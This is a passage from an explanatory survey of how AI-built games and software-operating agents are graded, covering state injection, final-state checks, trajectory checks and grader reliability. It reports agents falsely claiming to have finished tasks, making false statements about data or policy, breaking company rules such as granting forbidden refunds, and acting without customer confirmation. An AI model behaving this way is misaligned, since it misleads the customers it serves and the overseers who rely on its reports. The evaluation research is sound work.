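A game can follow every rule in its specification and still be boring. Of the four qualities that Zhou and colleagues' raters graded, playability was the most strongly related to the overall score and stability the least. Playability still had the strongest relation when one half of the raters graded the four qualities and the other half gave the overall scores, so the result wasn't just due to individuals giving similar marks to everything. However, these ratings measure perceived quality relative to a commercial game, and a minute or so of play is little evidence of whether anyone would want to play again.

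People also play-test games generated for other purposes. In *AI GameStore* (2026), a model wrote games and repaired them until they passed its own automated tests. People then played each game and asked for changes until they considered it good, which took an average of 4.7 rounds of about two minutes each. Some of those changes probably fixed bugs that the automated tests had missed, and others were matters of taste that the tests had not settled.

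A program can partly measure a puzzle's difficulty without human players. *PuzzleScript* is a language for puzzle games in which the player makes one move at a time, so a program can search through the possible sequences of moves. *ScriptDoctor* (2025) uses such a search to check whether a generated level has a solution, how long the solution is and how many positions the search examined. If the search covers every reachable position without finding a solution, the level is impossible. Solution length is a less reliable guide to quality, because many good human-designed puzzles have short solutions.

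Such a search is impractical for most action games, and automated players are poor judges of difficulty because they don't react at human speed. A program that reads the game's state can easily beat a level that is brutal for people, while an agent that needs seconds to decide can fail a level that people find easy. In the gold-mining game from You et al., the grader reported that the hook swung too fast for reliable progress. The game could be at fault, or the grader could be too slow, and the simplest way to find out is to have a few people play it.

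## How can a harness test late states without playing through to them?

A grader that can't earn enough gold in the first level of the gold-mining game never reaches the second, so it can't grade anything there. This problem gets worse as games get longer, which is why normal play gave verdicts on so few of the rules in Lee and colleagues' big games.

A harness can start a session from a state in which the tested rule's conditions already hold. Lee and colleagues tested 86 rules from 50 of their games in normal play, then tested the unverified ones again. Starting the second session from such a state raised the share of rules with a clear verdict from 40.5% to 48.5%, while a second session of normal play raised it only to 41.0%.

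Prepared states added much more in the main test of nine models, 52.7 percentage points. But each unresolved rule in that test also got up to two attempts of its own, so part of the gain probably came from targeting one rule at a time. Rules found to work made up 41.1 of the points gained, and rules found to be broken made up the other 11.6.

The usual way to prepare a state is state injection, which means setting a running program's internal values so a test can start from a chosen situation. The grader from You et al. used state injection to reach the shop in the gold-mining game.

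### From a requirement to an injected state

Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *GameGen-Verifier*, built a harness that tests games almost entirely by state injection. First, a language model breaks the specification into small claims of the form

(P, a, Q),

where P is a precondition, a is a short series of actions, and Q is the result that should follow. The form comes from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for reasoning about programs. The model keeps a claim only if the harness can construct P directly, a is short, and Q is clear enough for a pass or fail.

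Suppose that, under a game's specification, the player wins by killing the dragon in the last arena. The precondition could be that the player is standing next to the dragon, which has one health point left. The action is one press of the attack key, and the expected result is a victory screen within a second.

Next, an agent reads the game's source code to find the variables that describe this situation. The harness launches a fresh copy of the game and sets them, for example like this:

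```
game.loadScene("arena");
game.dragon.phase = 2;
game.dragon.health = 1;
game.player.health = 100;
game.player.x = game.dragon.x - 20;
```

The harness then presses the attack key and collects screenshots, logs and internal values. A vision model judges whether the expected result occurred, and ordinary code checks it when the program exposes the result as a value. If the dragon dies and the game carries on, the requirement fails after a few seconds of testing, without playing through the earlier levels.

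A harness can run several tests for one claim to cover boundary cases. In this example, if the program declares victory only when the dragon's health is exactly 0, a 1-point blow wins the game, but a 5-point blow takes the health from 1 to −4 and the game never ends. A tester who tried only the 1-point blow would miss the bug.

Each test has its own copy of the game, so the harness can run many at once, and a crash in one doesn't affect the others. A failed test counts against the requirement it covers and any requirement that depends on it. The remaining requirements pass.

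### The test on 100 games

Jia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 build a web game from each of 100 specifications in seven genres. Three experts played every game and marked the requirements it failed to meet. A requirement counted as failed if at least two experts marked it.

The researchers compared state injection with two versions of an agent that plays the game. The first version played and reported whatever it had checked. The harness kept sending the second version back until every requirement had a verdict or the permitted attempts ran out. Each method graded each game five times. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4, the underlying model that gave state injection its best score. Precision and recall are calculated for pass verdicts.

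| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Seconds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State injection | 92.2% | 91.2% | 100.0% | 443 |
| Playing agent, made to cover everything | 58.8% | 96.8% | 48.4% | 7,356 |
| Playing agent, no coverage rule | 1.1% | 66.7% | 0.9% | 387 |

State injection took about a seventeenth of the time that the playing agent needed to cover everything. These are elapsed times, though, and the harness runs its tests in parallel. In a separate comparison, Jia and colleagues ran the same injected tests inside a single coding-agent session that handed them out to sub-agents. This took 1,293 seconds, compared with 457 in their own harness, so scheduling accounts for nearly a factor of three. They don't report total compute, so state injection may save less money than time.

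### What the 92.2% contains

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many requirements the experts passed. Jia and colleagues don't report this number, but it follows approximately from the others. Let p be the share of requirements that the experts passed. A recall of 100% means that state injection never failed a requirement that the experts had passed, so all its errors are false passes. Then

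accuracy = 1 − p × (1/precision − 1),

and therefore

p = (1 − 0.922) / (1/0.912 − 1) ≈ 0.81.

For 1,000 requirements, this calculation gives the following counts:

| | Experts passed | Experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| State injection passed | 808 | 78 |
| State injection failed | 0 | 114 |

A grader that passed every requirement without opening the game would score about 81%. State injection scores 11 points higher and caught 114 of the 192 real failures (about 59%). With Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, that baseline is again 81%, but state injection caught only about 49% of the failures.

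The calculation is approximate because the published figures are not fully consistent. All the rows describe the same games, so p should be the same in each. But the results with Kimi 2.6 as the underlying model imply a p of 87%, while those of the playing agent in the table's second row are possible only if p is at most 77%. Perhaps the researchers averaged the measures in a way that breaks the simple formula. If false passes stay at 7.8% of requirements, the share of failures caught is about 66% for a p of 77% and 40% for a p of 87%. Across that range, state injection missed at least a third of the failures that people found.

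Some of those failures may have had no test, since the model may overlook claims in the specification, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, and others may have had a test that the game passed. The published results don't distinguish between these cases.

The comparison with the playing agent is less informative than it looks, because the two methods treat missing evidence differently. State injection passes a requirement unless a test has shown a failure. The playing agent may answer "unverified", and the appendix shows that this answer always counts as wrong for accuracy. It also counts as a miss for recall if the experts passed the requirement.

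The last row of the table shows the effect most clearly. The agent without a coverage rule usually stopped after a few easy checks and left nearly every requirement unverified, so its accuracy was 1.1%. If its unverified requirements had counted as passes, as they do for state injection, it would have scored roughly 80% with no more testing.

For the agent that had to cover everything, the published results don't split its misses into unverified and wrongly failed requirements, so its accuracy under the other rule could be anywhere from 59% to about 98%. If p is 77%, the agent correctly failed about 93% of the broken requirements, far more than state injection did. So the test does not establish that state injection finds more faults than playing. It does show that the playing agent confirmed fewer than half of the working requirements, even with two hours per game.

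The 100% recall is also surprising. State injection can reach states that a human player may never get to, so it should find some faults that the experts missed, and each of those would count as a false fail. The harness also fails a requirement if it can't set up the state after several attempts, which should produce a few more false fails. It's unclear why neither happened. A fairer experiment would allow "unverified" as a result for both methods and have people check the late states too, starting from the same prepared situations.

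### How a prepared state can mislead

A harness that sets the game's state directly may create a situation no player could reach. Suppose a dragon enters its second phase at half health. If the harness sets the dragon's health to 1 but leaves it in its first phase, the game may crash or behave oddly, and the grader will then fail a game that works.

An injection can also be incomplete, because programs often hold the same fact in two places and the injection can change only one of them. Examples are a health value and the length of a health bar, or an enemy and a list of living enemies. Jia and colleagues accept an injected state if it is equivalent for the test's purposes, even if it doesn't reproduce details such as animation frames and unfinished background tasks. This is usually reasonable, but some bugs consist of an unfinished background task.

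The method also depends on access to the program. Jia and colleagues tested only web games, partly because JavaScript programs often let their variables be changed while they run. They also needed the source code to know which variables to set, so a grader with only a web address would have to guess.

A test that starts in a late state skips everything before it, so it doesn't check whether players can reach that state. If the first gap in a platform game is too wide to jump, every later level may still pass its tests even though no player can reach it.

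A test's starting point affects how easily it can find bugs. In the apple-catching game from earlier, three bugs are slow or hard to reach by playing from the beginning: the game doesn't speed up if the score skips 10, the end screen always shows 0 points, and the old clock keeps running in the second round.

| Prepared state | What the harness does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 9, golden apple just above the basket | Lets the apple fall | Finds the missing speed-up in about a second |
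| Score of 5, one second left | Waits | Finds the wrong end screen |
| Second round, 60 seconds left | Watches the clock | Misses the clock bug |
| First round, one second left | Waits, clicks the play-again button, watches the clock | Finds the clock bug |

The third test misses the bug because it sets the round number to 2 without clicking the button, and only the click starts a second clock. It seems best to inject a state from shortly before the event that might cause trouble and let the game carry out the event. A test that starts just after the event is likely to skip the code that contains the fault.

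### A way in that the builder provides

Each of the 47 tasks in *GAMEASG-BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks a coding agent for a browser game with four extra functions, which reset the game, load a named situation, perform a player's action and report the current state. Testers then don't have to search each game's source code for the right variables, which is laborious and may go wrong. The functions have the same names and meanings for every agent that attempts a task, so one set of tests works on all the resulting games.

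A loaded situation must be one that a player could reach in ordinary play, and loading it must not produce the result under test. In the dragon example, the function may leave the dragon with one health point, but the player must land the winning blow. These rules exclude many impossible states, but they can't guarantee that a player can reach the situation in the actual game, because a bug may prevent it.

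GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested. Its games passed 93.2% of the browser tests on average, but only 26 of the 47 games passed every required check. Seven of the other 21 failed a check of their source code. Most of the source code checks only search for text patterns, so some of the seven may work properly when played.

Two failures show what can go wrong after a harness loads a state. In *Diner Dasher*, also by GPT-6 Astra, the player serves customers by dragging food to them. The harness loaded a situation in which the tray held the right item, looked up the on-screen positions of the item and the customer, and dragged the item to the customer with a real mouse movement. This did not serve the customer, and neither did a touch gesture. The game had passed its source-code checks and the tests of whether it starts and provides the four functions. If the harness had served the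 customer through the function for player actions, it might never have run the mouse-handling code.

Another agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found a fault of this kind in its own work. It wrote 27 tests for a game called *Sortie*, and all of them passed using the added functions. Then a real mouse drag failed, because the game drew its items lower on the screen than the positions it reported. The agent corrected the positions, and the drag worked.

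The second failure occurred in *Turbo Smash Beast*, a driving game by the same model. Resetting the game or loading a situation switches on a test mode that stops the game's clock from running by itself. So when the harness loaded a situation and pressed the driving keys, the car didn't accelerate or coast.

The agent had missed this because it had tested the two parts separately. It moved the clock forward by command when testing through the added functions. It also drove the car successfully with real key presses, but on a freshly loaded page with test mode off. It never loaded a situation and then drove with the clock running normally.

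An ordinary player would never switch on the test mode, so this car may drive well in normal play and fail only under the harness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues count the game as a failure because the builder had to supply working test functions, but that is arguably a false fail for the game itself. A false pass would be worse for a grader. A game whose clock never runs by itself would be unplayable, yet it could pass every test that moves the clock forward by command.

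### Keeping the clock honest

A game updates its state in small steps called ticks, often 60 times a second. A harness that advances the game one tick at a time can check what happens at each step. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of 72 tasks for the Godot game engine, checks individual ticks because a run can break the rules along the way and still end in a state that looks valid. Controlling ticks also makes failures easier to reproduce.

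A harness can save time without changing how the clock works. To test what happens when a ten-minute countdown ends, it can set the remaining time to two seconds and let the countdown finish normally. Lee and colleagues do this on a smaller scale to test a counter that moves from 59 to 60. Their program sets the counter to 59 and lets the game advance it to 60. Setting it to 60 directly could skip the code that detects the change.

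After loading a state, a harness should act through the real keyboard, mouse or touch screen and leave the clock running at normal speed for at least some of its tests. Loading the same state again and doing nothing is also a useful check. If the victory screen appears without an attack on the dragon, injecting the state caused the victory, and the first test is not evidence that the attack works.

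*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) is stricter in its tests of game rules. The test programs may read a game's internal values but may not set them, and they may not replace the clock or the random numbers. They have to reach every starting situation through the game's own operations. This rules out impossible states, but a test may again be unable to reach its starting situation. When that happens, Bai and colleagues generally leave the requirement it was meant to check out of the score, unless running the test has shown that the game itself prevents this situation from being reached.

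### Playing through as well

The simplest way to catch faults on the way to a late state is to play the whole game at least once. *From Code to Playable Systems* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for 50 games on five engines, including Unity and Unreal Engine. Builders must provide a function that loads named states through the game's own loading code, and every action in a test arrives as real input. The harness also checks the game's reports against a second source, such as the screen image or a log entry.

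Starting tests in later states keeps one fault from affecting the rest of the score. If one level never loads, the game loses only the points for that level. In a separate test, the harness plays the game from beginning to end using only the player's controls, though it may read the game's state to decide what to press. This playthrough takes about 39 steps on average. If it fails, the game can get at most half the points for appearance.

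Across 1,050 attempts by seven combinations of model and coding tool, only 16% produced a game whose ending the harness could reach. Tests from prepared states alone would have given many of the others credit for late levels without checking whether a player could reach them. The tasks were feasible, since versions that engineers built with the help of coding agents averaged 96.4 out of 100.

Dong and colleagues also tested their harness on deliberately broken games. Each game had four faulty versions, with a fault in compiling, feedback, a transition between states, or saving. The harness detected all 200 faulty versions. That result is less impressive because they released a task only after its tests had caught all four faults, but it does show that the tests can fail a bad game. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked their tests only against 47 working games, which can reveal tests that wrongly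 fail a good game but not tests that wrongly pass a bad one.

When a harness can't load a state, either the game or the harness may be at fault. Jia and colleagues' harness retries and then marks the requirement as failed. Dong and colleagues mark a check as failed only if the game is responsible, for instance because the builder left out the loading function. If their harness is at fault and another route doesn't work either, they leave the check out of the score. This more careful rule excluded at most 2.9% of the points on any engine.

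A harness can also record how it reached each state. When Bai and colleagues rate how games feel to play, they let an agent set a game's values if it can't reach a moment by playing, a shortcut they forbid in their tests of the rules. The agent reached 37% of the recorded moments through ordinary input and needed help with the rest. A model then rated how clearly the game responded at each moment and whether the player would know what to do next.

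The help seems to have had little effect on those ratings. When Bai and colleagues counted only the moments the agent had reached by itself, the average scores of the four models' games changed by at most 1.2 points out of 100. But a good rating for an assisted moment covers only the experience after the player gets there. Every recording is labeled, so a developer can find the assisted moments and check whether a player can reach them.

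## When is a correct final state not enough to pass an agent that operates software?

In the tests so far, the grader looked for faults in something an agent had built. When an agent instead operates existing software, for example to book a flight, the grader usually relies on a final-state check.

### Why graders check the final state

Many early tests of web agents compared the agent's actions with a stored list of correct actions. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) objected that agents can usually reach a goal in several ways, so this comparison can fail an agent that found another good route. Their benchmark has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. It checks the sites' data for the required changes and compares the agent's answers to questions with stored answers. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 desktop tasks, each with a prepared starting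 state and its own checking script.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, use a stricter comparison. Their agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, with another language model playing the customer. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules allow only one of the two. She prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. The correct result is a return of the bottle and nothing else. The score is

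r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the entire final database matches the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that also exchanges the pet bed scores 0, because the database then contains a change that it shouldn't.

A pure final-state check depends only on the last state, sₙ in the earlier notation. Two runs that end in the same state therefore always get the same verdict, whatever happened in between. The benefit, as Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Matter of TASTE*, is that many different trajectories can be correct as long as they reach the target state. The agent may search by date or by price, or take a wrong turn and go back, and whoever writes the check doesn't have to anticipate any of it.

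The check also doesn't rely on the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines customer-service runs in which the agent said it had finished but the database showed it had not.

But the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return. If the agent returns the bottle without asking, the database ends up the same as if the customer had confirmed.

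### The right ticket in three bad runs

Suppose that a traveller has a seat on a Thursday flight and asks an agent to buy her another ticket, for the 9 a.m. flight on Friday. She wants no extras, and the agent must not touch her Thursday booking. When the agent stops, a program looks for a Friday ticket in her name and finds one. It would find one after each of these runs:

- The agent accepts an offer of travel insurance at the checkout, which adds $25 to the bill.
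- The agent cancels the Thursday booking, realises its mistake and restores it. For two minutes, someone else could have bought the seat.
- The website issues the ticket immediately but charges the card ten minutes later. The bank declines the payment, and the website cancels the ticket.

The table compares four ways of grading a good run and these three. Restoring the booking is assumed to put back an identical record.

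| Run | Look for the ticket | Compare the whole database | Check every step | Look for the ticket a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ticket | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Unrequested insurance | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Cancelled and restored booking | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Payment fails later | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only the first run should pass, and no single grading method rejects all the other runs. The insurance is a lasting side effect, so a broad enough database comparison will detect it, but the cancellation shows up only in the agent's steps.

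Even a complete record of the agent's steps doesn't show the failed payment, because the payment fails after the record ends. The grader has to inspect the state again later to catch it. The agent may not be to blame, but the traveller still has no ticket, so a grader that reports success is wrong.

### How often correct results hide broken rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among runs that had passed τ-bench. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the airline and shop tasks four times, and GPT-5 then judged the full transcripts. A run still counted as a pass only if the agent had respected the customer's wishes, answered every question or explained why not, obeyed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately and claimed only actions it had taken.

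Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of passing runs broke at least one of these requirements. Cao and colleagues call these runs corrupt successes. No model completed more than 24% of tasks properly in all four attempts.

The word "corrupt" covers faults of very different severity. Giving a refund that the policy forbids is more serious than leaving a minor question unanswered, but either one disqualifies a run. The judge was also a language model, and some of the runs it graded were its own model's. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand and found a distinct pattern of violations for each model. They also found flaws in the benchmark, such as tasks that leave out legitimate actions and runs that succeeded only because the simulated customer behaved oddly. The range of 27% to 78% is therefore a rough estimate of how often something was wrong, and it doesn't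 show how often a customer was harmed.

Many of these faults are in what the agent said. For Mistral-Large-3, most were false statements about data or policy. For example, an agent can update the database correctly but tell the customer the wrong refund rule.

*Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) reports an even higher share in an IBM system. Its agents divide a company's revenue among nine applications by how much processor time, memory and traffic each uses. A second task also compares revenue with cost. The agent has to fetch the usage data, store it, read it back, calculate the shares and write the results. The rules specify the tools, their arguments and their order.

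Vo and colleagues ran the two tasks 240 times with three models, two agent programs and two versions of the written instructions. Seven checks covered the final state of each run, including the calculated amounts and the structure of the response. Of the 164 runs that passed all seven, 151 (92%) broke at least one other rule.

This percentage is less bad than it sounds, because the revenue task has 97 rules besides the seven final checks and breaking one is enough to flag a run. If each rule independently had a 2% chance of being broken, 86% of runs would break at least one. The actual failures were less evenly spread across the rules. In 75 of the 120 revenue runs, for example, the agent stored the usage data with incorrect arguments.

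Vo and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, gave no severity ratings, and say that a flagged run isn't necessarily a confirmed defect. In some breaches, the agent had only used a harmless utility that wasn't on the list of permitted tools, although removing that rule left the count at 151. Other breaches revealed gaps in the instructions. For example, the rule required a value of zero when there was no sound way to divide a machine's memory among its applications, but this wasn't in the agent's instructions.

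Still, some of these breaches could matter. An agent that doesn't read the stored data back may get the right answer only because the write succeeded, and checking the final amounts won't reveal the problem until a write fails.

### Good work that a final-state check rejects

Final-state checks also fail some runs that should pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five public benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every run from its actions and screenshots, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

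They concluded that 23 of the 150 failing grades (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in the other seven the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Good work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

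On WebArena, one agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts but failed because its answer didn't match the stored text. Most of the OSWorld errors came from the checking script rejecting valid solutions it hadn't allowed for. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. So although a final-state check accepts any sequence of steps, it can still reject valid results.

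The total of 15.3% is uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on which model or group of people judged them. The review also covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often these benchmarks pass a bad run. Dong, Ma and colleagues explain that this could happen when a task prescribes a method, because a check of the finished file will also give credit to an agent that used a different one.

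Seeing the trajectory helped the two AI judges recognise good runs. Without screenshots, one judge recognised 8 good runs instead of 14, and the other recognised 6 instead of 10. A grader that looks at the steps is therefore not always stricter.

### Grading the steps and the result separately

On a public website such as Amazon, the grader can't inspect the database at all and has to work from what the agent saw and did. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a grader for this situation, the Universal Verifier. It gives each run two grades. The outcome grade is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the parts of the task:

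process score = points earned / points available.

Process and outcome scores differ mainly when something outside the agent's control gets in the way. If an agent finds the right product but meets a login page and has no password, it can receive the full process score even though the outcome is a failure. This distinction is useful to developers because they can't fix that failure by improving the agent.

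The verifier first has a language model write the scoring criteria from the task alone, so that the model can't adapt them to what the agent did. The verifier then scores the agent's written actions, rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the verifier relies on the screenshot. One typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 language model calls.

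A separate pass then checks the run for side effects, because criteria written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, the user asked the agent to compare two shops' shipping options for a car part, and the agent also added the part to the cart. A side effect like this normally makes the outcome a failure but only partly reduces the process score.

Failing an agent for leaving an item in a cart seems harsh. Some shops show the exact shipping cost only after a customer adds the item, so the agent may have had a good reason to add it and then not removed it. An unwanted purchase would be much worse, but both count as failures.

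Side effects were rare in the runs that Rosset and colleagues graded. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the verifier reported at most two side effects per hundred runs, compared with at least 40 false or unsupported claims. These counts leave out anything the verifier missed. Agents that mostly shop or manage accounts might also cause more side effects than agents that mostly search.

Rosset and colleagues report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, whether this holds depends on which human verdicts are used. Outside testers graded 106 runs twice, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then after reading it and the reasons for it. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

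| Human verdicts | Accepted by people | Accepted by both | Only the verifier accepted | Only people accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verifier's | 29 | 11 | 4 | 18 | 0.39 |
| After seeing the verifier's | 17 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 0.63 |

Before they saw the verifier's verdicts, the testers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57. The verifier reached that level only when compared with people who had already read its reasoning. It rejected 18 of the 29 runs that people had accepted in their first set of verdicts.

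Some of those 18 were probably bad runs. One tester had passed a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, then learned from the verifier that a cheaper one was visible in the results. But other testers may have deferred to a confident explanation, since 31 of the 34 individual verdicts that changed went from pass to fail. The true level of agreement is probably between the two rows.

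On a separate set of 140 runs, graded by Rosset and colleagues' own experts, the verifier agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.64. It accepted about 1% of the runs the experts failed and rejected about 32% of those they passed, so it seems much better at rejecting bad runs than at accepting good ones.

### When the records change during the run

In the examples so far, the correct final state was fixed before the agent started. In real offices, someone else may change a record while the agent is working. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) includes tests that deliberately make such changes.

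In one test, an agent books a clinic appointment. The booking site first shows the location of a session. After the agent has received that page, its next booking request triggers a change of location in the database, with no announcement. The original page stays available and now shows the new location. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 such tasks under three conditions:

| What the agent saw before confirming | Successful bookings |
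|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the session | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, with the new location | 15 of 16 |

The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs where it got just a reminder. All three conditions included the same hidden change, so comparing them shows how much the display helped.

The grade depends mainly on the final records. The booking must be correct, the agent must have submitted it only once and changed nothing else, and its report must match what it did. Kadu and colleagues record whether the agent looked at the session again but don't require it to, because an agent that already has the new location doesn't need to look again.

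Graders also need the trajectory to establish that the test itself worked. A wrong location in the final booking could mean that the agent missed the change, that the change happened before the agent saw the old location, or that the promised notice never reached the agent. The final record is the same in each case, so the harness also logs what the site sent, what the agent received and when the database changed. Runs with a faulty test don't count for or against the agent.

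A second test concerns insurance claims. The correct payment is

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit),

and the limit changes while the agent is working. Claude Opus 5 requested the policy again after the change in all ten runs without extra information, and approved the right amount every time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in one run of ten and succeeded in one. When the current policy appeared before approval, Sonnet succeeded in nine. (That improvement was no longer statistically significant after correction for all 12 tests in the study.)

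A careless agent can also be right by luck. Suppose a customer claims $550 with a $100 deductible, and the payment limit falls from $700 to $500. The payment is $450 under either limit, so an agent that used the old one would pass. A well-chosen task can make this mistake visible in the final state. If the claim is $900 instead, the agent pays $700 under the old limit and $500 under the new one. Kadu and colleagues run simple scripts that make such mistakes on purpose, to confirm that each task can expose them.

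Recording more evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. An AI agent from outside the project corrupted the saved records of finished runs to test the grading pipeline. The pipeline caught 25 of 39 corruptions, accepted 12 as clean, and gave no clear verdict on the other two. Simple checks of the logs caught four. The pipeline also wrongly rejected three of 16 sound records, though Kadu and colleagues dispute some of the verdicts the outside agent expected.

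### The case against grading the trajectory

If trajectory grading compares a run with one reference route, it will penalise an agent that found a different one, which is the problem final-state checks were meant to solve. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *DynSTEER* that grading each step by itself is unreliable, because a single step lacks context and ordinary retries look like mistakes.

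In the flight example, the agent might open the wrong date before going back to choose Friday, check the baggage rules unnecessarily, or click twice because the page was slow. None of this harms the traveller. A grader that deducts points for each detour without weighting faults by how much they matter would rank this run below one that went straight to the checkout and bought the insurance.

Shi and colleagues try to keep the benefits by checking milestones instead of a complete route. Before the agent starts, a language model drafts several plans for the task. The harness keeps as milestones only the steps that appear in more than half of the valid plans, along with the order they must happen in. The agent can take any actions between milestones.

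This allows more routes, but it can still treat a common step as a necessary one. If three of the five plans use the search form, that step may become a milestone, and an agent that opens the flight from a link in an email would miss it. On two benchmarks, Shi and colleagues' method separated the average scores of four models more clearly than grading each run as a whole did. Wider gaps are useful for ranking models if the differences are real, but they don't show that the individual grades are right.

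A rule about the trajectory is easier to defend if it forbids a particular harm, such as cancelling the Thursday booking, than if it prescribes a single route, such as opening the search page, selecting Friday and then sorting by price. A rule against cancelling the booking allows the agent to take any route that leaves the booking alone.

### Comparing everything that changed

Defenders of final-state checks can reply that most side effects leave traces in the final state, and that a grader misses them only because it checks too little of it. The program that searched for the Friday ticket could have compared the whole database before and after the run, as τ-bench in effect does. It would then have found the insurance without examining the agent's steps.

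Such a comparison can allow for harmless changes. Let D be the set of changes between the first state and the last, R the changes that the task requires, and P any others that are permitted. The run passes if

R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ P.

In the flight example, R contains the new ticket and its payment, and P might contain a new login time and a confirmation email. The insurance is in neither set, so the run fails. In a test like the one by Kadu and colleagues, P would also include the change the harness makes on purpose.

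This works well for lasting side effects and is probably the best first improvement to a narrow check. But someone has to write down R and P, which is hard when several outcomes are acceptable. If the traveller will take any flight on Friday morning, each flight needs its own version of R. Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by making each customer's instructions so specific that only one final database was correct. This took repeated trial runs, more than 40 for each task in the shop.

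Adding a few checks of the final state may catch few additional failures. When Vo and colleagues graded their runs on the final amounts alone, 175 passed. Expanding to seven checks rejected only 11 of these, and 151 of the remaining 164 broke some other rule. However, some of those rules concern stored intermediate data, so comparing every table would probably have caught some of what they count as trajectory failures.

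The final state can include a record of the agent's earlier actions. If the airline keeps a permanent log of cancellations, the log will record that the agent cancelled and restored the Thursday booking. The grader can then read part of the trajectory from the database, which may take less work and be more reliable than going through screenshots.

A correct final state is not enough when an agent can do something wrong without changing the records. For example, an agent can read another customer's file without altering it. An agent that pays before asking for permission can leave the database in the same state as one that asks first. Unless the system stores the conversation, the database also doesn't show what the agent told the customer.

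### Which requirements need the trajectory

A correct final state is not enough if the grader can imagine two runs that end in the same state, only one of which meets the requirement. The grader then needs evidence from during the run. Otherwise, the final state is enough, provided the grader checks all of it.

| Requirement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The Friday ticket exists, with the right name and price | Final state |
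| The agent bought nothing else | Full comparison of the first and last states |
| The ticket is still valid after payment | A later check of the state |
| The agent never cancelled the Thursday booking, even briefly | Trajectory, or a permanent log of changes |
| The agent asked before paying | Trajectory, including the order of messages and actions |
| The agent did not open other customers' files | Trajectory, or a log of what it read |
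| The agent told the traveller the correct price | The agent's messages |
| The agent used a prescribed method | Trajectory, unless the method leaves a mark on the result |

A final-state check is enough for much ordinary work, such as changing a setting or renaming a file, where the user cares about the result and no rule restricts how the agent gets there. Trajectory checks matter more when the agent handles money, private data or someone else's property, because those tasks usually have rules about permission and the order of steps.

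Every trajectory rule should come from the user's request, the organisation's policy or a harm that the user would clearly object to. Otherwise the grader is enforcing its own idea of how to do the job. For example, suppose an agent approves the right amount for an insurance claim with the policy's current limit already on the screen. It should pass unless the insurer requires it to reread the policy first, even if rereading would be good practice.

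## How often is the runtime grader itself wrong?

A grader that runs an artifact may still fail to collect the evidence it needs or misinterpret what it collects. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that interaction improves grading. Its agent used web applications as a person would, but it agreed with people no more often than a model that mainly read the code.

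### An agent level with a code reader

Li and colleagues started with 10,501 requests from the voting site WebDev Arena, each with two competing applications and a user's vote. They removed duplicates, unclear requests, requests that needed little interaction and applications that wouldn't run. From the remaining 1,713 pairs they sampled 700, then dropped 46 while labelling, which left 654.

Li and colleagues replaced the original votes with new labels. When two annotators used both applications in 100 of the pairs, they agreed with each other on 65% and with the original voters on only 53%. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model write a rubric for each request, with about 30 yes-or-no checks of the application's purpose, visible elements and interactive behaviour. With a rubric, annotators agreed on about 90% of pairs. Two of the authors then labelled the whole set. They preferred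 the first application in 269 pairs and the second in 276, and called the other 109 ties. A grader that always chose the second application would agree with these labels 42% of the time.

The interactive grader was UI-TARS-1.5, an agent from ByteDance that operates a computer by looking at the screen. It worked through the rubric for each application, and the application with the higher weighted pass rate was ranked as better. This ranking matched the human label in 60.55% of pairs.

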